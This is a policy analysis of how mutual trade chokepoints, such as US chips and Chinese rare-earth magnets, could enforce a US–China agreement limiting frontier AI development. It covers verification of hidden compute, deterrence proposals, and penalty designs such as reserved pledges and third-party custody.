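*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a club led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits with other countries and keep dangerous systems out of non-members' hands. A member that broke the rules would risk losing access to advanced chips and software. O'Keefe says the allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, so the club could harm a violator a lot. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a similar scheme, in which countries without certified AI rules could not import advanced chips.

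Both schemes assume that only one side can harm the other. That is reasonable for most countries, which control nothing essential to American factories. China is the main exception and the country whose compliance matters most to Washington. O'Keefe left open whether the club should admit countries that aren't democracies.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, wants an international agreement, with China as a central party, to prevent superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) until someone knows how to build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft. The agreement would ban training a model with more than $10^{24}$ calculations, somewhat fewer than several well-known models of 2025 needed. Anyone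 with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that acts only by consensus.

The draft assumes that the United States and China can hurt each other and can jointly hurt any other country. Its penalties rise from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. But the consensus rule would let either country block an inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had broken the agreement, so in a dispute between the two, the victim would have to act alone.

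The draft also has members promise not to retaliate against a measured "Protective Action", such as a cyberattack on a forbidden data centre. This promise doesn't cover retaliation against trade restrictions, because the draft lists them among the gentler steps to try before a Protective Action. Read literally, the draft would require China to tolerate the bombing of a forbidden data centre but allow it to answer a chip embargo by withholding magnets. This is probably an oversight, but it leaves the agreement vulnerable to the kind of counter-threat that worked in 2025.

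*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterrence by sabotage, under the name mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If one country made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would disable the project, starting with covert sabotage and moving on to open cyberattacks or missiles if necessary. MAIM assumes that each side can see what the other is building and can disable it.

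Critics doubt both parts. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that AI improves gradually, so a rival can always take one more small step without clearly crossing a line. Sabotage may also only delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11% of the vulnerable centrifuges. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, in AI Frontiers, focuses on how poorly rivals can observe each other's progress. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, add that a country that gives up an AI project ends up about as badly off as if it had lost the project to sabotage, so the threat gives it little reason to stop.

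Rivals may not believe the threat either. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that American policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if governments protect their AI projects well against hackers and saboteurs, missiles will be the only threat left.

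Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project for good, because each attack serves as a warning of worse to come. They expect the most dangerous stage, in which AI systems do AI research by themselves, to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also mention that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. A cut-off would be a sensible early step, because a government can reverse it and it is much less likely than a missile to start a war.

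Two proposals from RAND, an American research institute, rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want a more resilient AI industry, so that a race does less damage, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. If a country could withstand its rival's breakthrough, the rival would gain less by cheating, and a smaller economic hostage would be enough to deter it.

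### Five things that would have to be true

For mutual dependence to stabilise an AI agreement, five things have to be true:

1. Both governments fear the cut-off.
2. Each would detect a breach in time.
3. The injured government would respond.
4. Neither government uses the threat for anything else.
5. The threat lasts as long as the agreement.

The United States has reason to fear losing magnets, as the car plant closures of 2025 showed. China has less reason to fear losing American chips, because Washington already withholds the best ones and Beijing has discouraged companies from buying some of the others. An agreement could give China more to lose. Under the MIRI draft, chip sales between members would normally be approved, so China would gain a supply it could lose by cheating. Sharing the benefits of AI, as O'Keefe proposes, would have a similar effect, though he warns that a country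 might take the shared chips and then break its promises.

Selling China more chips in order to have something to take away would also leave Washington less time to respond if China cheats. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first the follower gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it, so a follower that cheats needs 12 months to catch up. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

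### Finding a breach in time

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for verifying and enforcing AI agreements. They think inspectors could track new chips from the factory, because so few companies make them, and could monitor the chips in known data centres. Hidden sites are harder to find. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on a building of its size. But the cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 fit in a shipping container. A government that tried to conceal a site might be able to hide one with 10,000 to 100,000. Roughly a million of the world's 20 million or so AI chips may be unaccounted for.

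The higher an agreement sets its limit, the longer a hidden site needs to reach it. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach their limit of $10^{24}$ calculations. Other proposals set the limit at $10^{25}$ or $10^{27}$. The table scales up from their estimate and ignores the losses from linking many chips together.

| Largest training run allowed | Time to exceed it with 10,000 hidden H100s | With 100,000 |
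|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ calculations | About a day | Under three hours |
| $10^{25}$ calculations | 12 days | About a day |
| $10^{27}$ calculations | Just over three years | About four months |

A chip embargo takes months to do damage and doesn't switch off the chips already at the hidden site, so it can't interrupt a violation that lasts a day. It might still deter one if the violator expected to be punished afterwards. But by then the new model would already exist, so the victim would have less reason to carry out the punishment. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes verifying that a country has deleted a model as an unsolved problem. Trade penalties are better suited to a long violation, such as a secret research programme with many training runs.

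The time available also shrinks during a pause, because both countries keep installing chips. In Gan's main example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74 months after two years. Cooperation stops being worthwhile in month 18.9, when the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months. At that point, the monitoring needed to deter cheating starts to cost more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

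Gan's numbers are illustrative, and several come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project that includes a five-year pause. But the basic point doesn't depend on them. It suggests that control over chip production could help an agreement more by limiting how many chips anyone has than by punishing cheats. The MIRI draft allows a cap on yearly chip production for this reason.

Governments could also test inspection methods before signing an agreement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes trying them on today's export controls, which already depend on knowing where chips are and who uses them. This would help American inspectors learn, but Chinese officials might be reluctant to accept methods that the United States had developed to enforce an embargo against China.

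### Whether anyone would act on it

Verification can detect a breach but can't punish it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* makes this point about its own proposals, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't specify how to respond to a violation. An international inspectorate wouldn't solve this problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, cannot enforce anything by itself, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts that an AI equivalent would have the same limitation.

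*The Closing Window* is more optimistic, arguing that leaders who are worried enough to restrain their own AI industry will probably be worried enough to punish a violator. But the same worry could lead a president to overlook a small breach, for fear that punishing it could end the agreement and restart the AI race.

The requirement that neither side use the threat for anything else is not met today. In 2025, China used its rare-earth controls to bargain over tariffs, chip-design software and the subsidiaries rule. The two governments could reserve the threat to cut off certain supplies for enforcing an AI agreement, but neither has suggested it.

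How long the threat must last depends on the agreement. START, the 1991 treaty that limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, had a term of 15 years and could be extended by five. A country could leave on six months' notice, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). The MIRI draft has no end date, and its authors think decades may be necessary. China's control of rare earths could probably support a five-year pause, since most refining will still be in China in 2035, but it is unlikely to support a thirty-year one.

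The MIRI draft would also treat the two countries' chokepoints differently. It restricts research on better chipmaking and would bar members from buying machines for making AI chips unless both Washington and Beijing agreed. China's dependence on foreign chips would therefore last as long as the agreement did, while the United States and its allies kept building magnet plants. A Chinese negotiator would surely notice this and might demand a large concession in return.

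These weaknesses compound each other. In the earlier hostage example, a 54% chance of detection and punishment was already too low to deter cheating. If there is also a 30% chance that a trade quarrel has used up the threat, the chance of detection and punishment falls to 38%. The hostage would then have to be worth more than 13, rather than 8, to deter a gain of 5.

### How dependence could undermine an agreement

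Mutual dependence might even weaken enforcement of an agreement. A country with a counter-chokepoint could cheat and then use it to escape punishment, as China might by withholding magnets. This objection is serious, but it applies only to penalties that the threat of a magnet shortage can deter. In Gan's model, the injured country responds to a breach by restarting its own AI development, which a magnet shortage would do little to prevent. Restarting development would mean giving up the agreement, however, so it is a poor response to a small or doubtful breach. A government would most want a trade penalty for those breaches, and a counter-chokepoint makes that penalty hard to use.

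A trade dispute could also end an agreement that both sides were keeping. If Washington raised tariffs and China stopped selling magnets, American officials who had been keeping the AI agreement partly to protect the magnet supply would have one less reason to continue. The AI talks survived the remote-access rule of November 2026, but neither side had much to lose by continuing them.

A Cold War case is more informative. In January 1980, in response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union and asked the Senate to delay approving SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The Senate never approved it, but both governments said they would respect its limits, and they largely did so until 1986. But losing grain sales was never the penalty for breaking SALT II, so restricting them over Afghanistan did not weaken the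 treaty's enforcement. If the penalty for breaking an AI agreement were losing access to chips or magnets, withholding them in a tariff dispute could weaken that agreement's enforcement.

The closing-window problem could affect an agreement years before either government loses its leverage, because expecting the loss could make them race sooner. Suppose the United States and China both expect China's hold over magnets to be too weak by the sixth year to deter American cheating. China would have a reason to cheat first, in the fifth year. Washington could foresee this and start preparing in the fourth.

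This reasoning assumes that both governments know roughly when the leverage will run out and that nothing else restrains them. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true. New refineries open late, and a government that fears losing control of its own AI has a reason to hold back whatever happens to magnet supplies. A short-term agreement with regular renewals would also let the two sides replace a weakening threat with a new one. But each renewal would give a government another chance to demand better terms, and an unrelated dispute could interfere.

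### When penalties replace goodwill

Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, question whether more coercion always helps. They cite some evidence from studies of private contracts that outside penalties can crowd out the parties' own reasons for keeping a promise. For example, a company that delivers on time to protect a business relationship might, once there is a fine for lateness, decide to deliver late and pay it. They conclude that the best mix of coercion and voluntary compliance varies by agreement.

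Their argument concerns courts, arbitrators and other third parties. When the injured country stops its own chip exports, no outsider is enforcing anything, so mutual chokepoints are arguably closer to voluntary compliance than to the coercion that worries them. The argument would apply more directly to a tribunal with the power to order embargoes. It is still a reason for some caution about attaching a penalty to every safety measure. Some Chinese researchers already want to test models for extreme risks, and they would find it harder to persuade others in China if testing looked like a concession to American pressure.

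### One breach, with and without a reserved pledge

A hypothetical breach shows how much the arrangements matter. Suppose an agreement bans a certain kind of training and China starts a secret run that needs ten months. Finishing it would be worth 20 to China and harm the United States by 40. Under a full chip cut-off, China loses 5 a month. The magnet figures come from the earlier example. The United States has two months' stock, and substitutes arrive eight months after a cut-off. The United States loses 15 in each month of shortage, while China loses 3 a month in sales. Penalties end when the run does, because nobody can undo a finished run.

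With general chokepoints, each government can withhold any supply for any purpose, and nothing obliges China to open a suspected site. A reserved pledge instead requires each government to set aside a supply that it may withhold only for a breach of the AI safety agreement, and refusing an inspection counts as a breach. Under this arrangement, a third country also stores six months' worth of magnets for the United States.

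| Months into the run | General chokepoints | Reserved pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | American intelligence finds the site. China refuses an inspection and calls the accusation an excuse for chip controls. | American intelligence finds the site. China refuses an inspection, which is itself a breach. |
| 3 | Washington stops chip sales. | Washington stops half of the pledged chips. |
| 4 | China stops selling magnets. | Washington stops the other half. China stops selling magnets, and the third country releases its reserve. |
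| 5 | Washington faces a loss of 90 and resumes chip sales to avoid it. | American factories keep running. China faces five more months without chips, opens the site and ends the run. |
| 10 | China finishes the run. | |

With general chokepoints, China gains 20 from cheating but loses 10 from two months without chips and 3 from a month without magnet sales, for a net gain of 7. If the American government foresaw the magnet cut-off, it might decide not to cut off chips, and China would then keep the full 20.

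With the reserved pledge, China loses 10.5 and gets nothing. It stops in the fifth month because finishing the run would gain it 20 but lose it another 25 in chips. If the building turned out to be a weather-forecasting centre, China could show it to inspectors during the third month and lose no more than 2.5.

The reserve of magnets matters more than the promise. Without the reserve, the United States would again face a loss of 90, and China's promise would be its only protection from a magnet cut-off. Early detection also matters. If American intelligence had found the site after five months instead of two, China would have lost 17.5 from the remaining chip penalties and would have been better off finishing.

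### Designing better penalties

Graduated penalties make it easier for a government to act on evidence that is good but not conclusive. In the invented breach, the United States loses only 2.5 of pressure in the first month by starting with half of the chips. But the violator may accept the small penalty and keep cheating while officials argue about the next step. The agreement should fix the dates of the later steps in advance, so that they take effect unless officials decide to stop them.

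Automatic restoration addresses the fear that a supplier will keep withholding goods after the violator has complied. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran made the penalty automatic instead. If a participant complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block their return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, although Russia and China rejected the step. An AI agreement could similarly restore supply a set time after inspectors confirmed that a violation had ended, unless both governments agreed to wait. But officials can always find a fault in a licence application, as the slow magnet licences after the Geneva deal of May 2025 suggest, so the agreement would have to measure restored supply by deliveries instead of permits.

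Exempting some goods from other disputes would keep the threat of cutting them off available to enforce the AI agreement. Buyers would at least notice a broken exemption as soon as a shipment failed to arrive, whereas a secret training run may go unnoticed for months. But the best goods to exempt are the ones both governments most want to use as leverage in other disputes. A small fixed quantity, such as the magnets for one industry, would be easier to agree on but would also deter less. Exempting the cameras, sensors and spare parts that inspectors need would be easier still, and would keep trade disputes from disrupting inspections.

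Third-party custody seems the most useful of these remedies, because it can protect a country that complies without protecting one that cheats. If the United States kept the six-month supply of magnets at home, it could use them even after breaking its promises, so China would have little leverage over it. A custodian could release the magnets only while the United States was complying. The IAEA's reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan is a precedent. It supplies countries that lose access to nuclear fuel, provided their inspection records are in order. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions this fuel bank as a possible model for sharing access to AI.

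Chips are harder to store, since they go out of date in a few years. Scher and colleagues suggest placing important data centres in third countries, where the host could confiscate them if their owner left the agreement. They also mention off switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips. A switch would work much faster than an embargo, but a hidden site wouldn't have one. Either government might also use its switch in a crisis over Taiwan.

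Any custodian would also have to decide who was cheating. Most countries with the warehouses and technical skill to hold the reserve depend on American chips, Chinese minerals or both, so the American or Chinese government could threaten the custodian with the kind of cut-off the reserve was meant to protect against. Splitting the stock among several custodians would make them harder to pressure, but they might disagree about the evidence, and factories could run out of magnets in the meantime.
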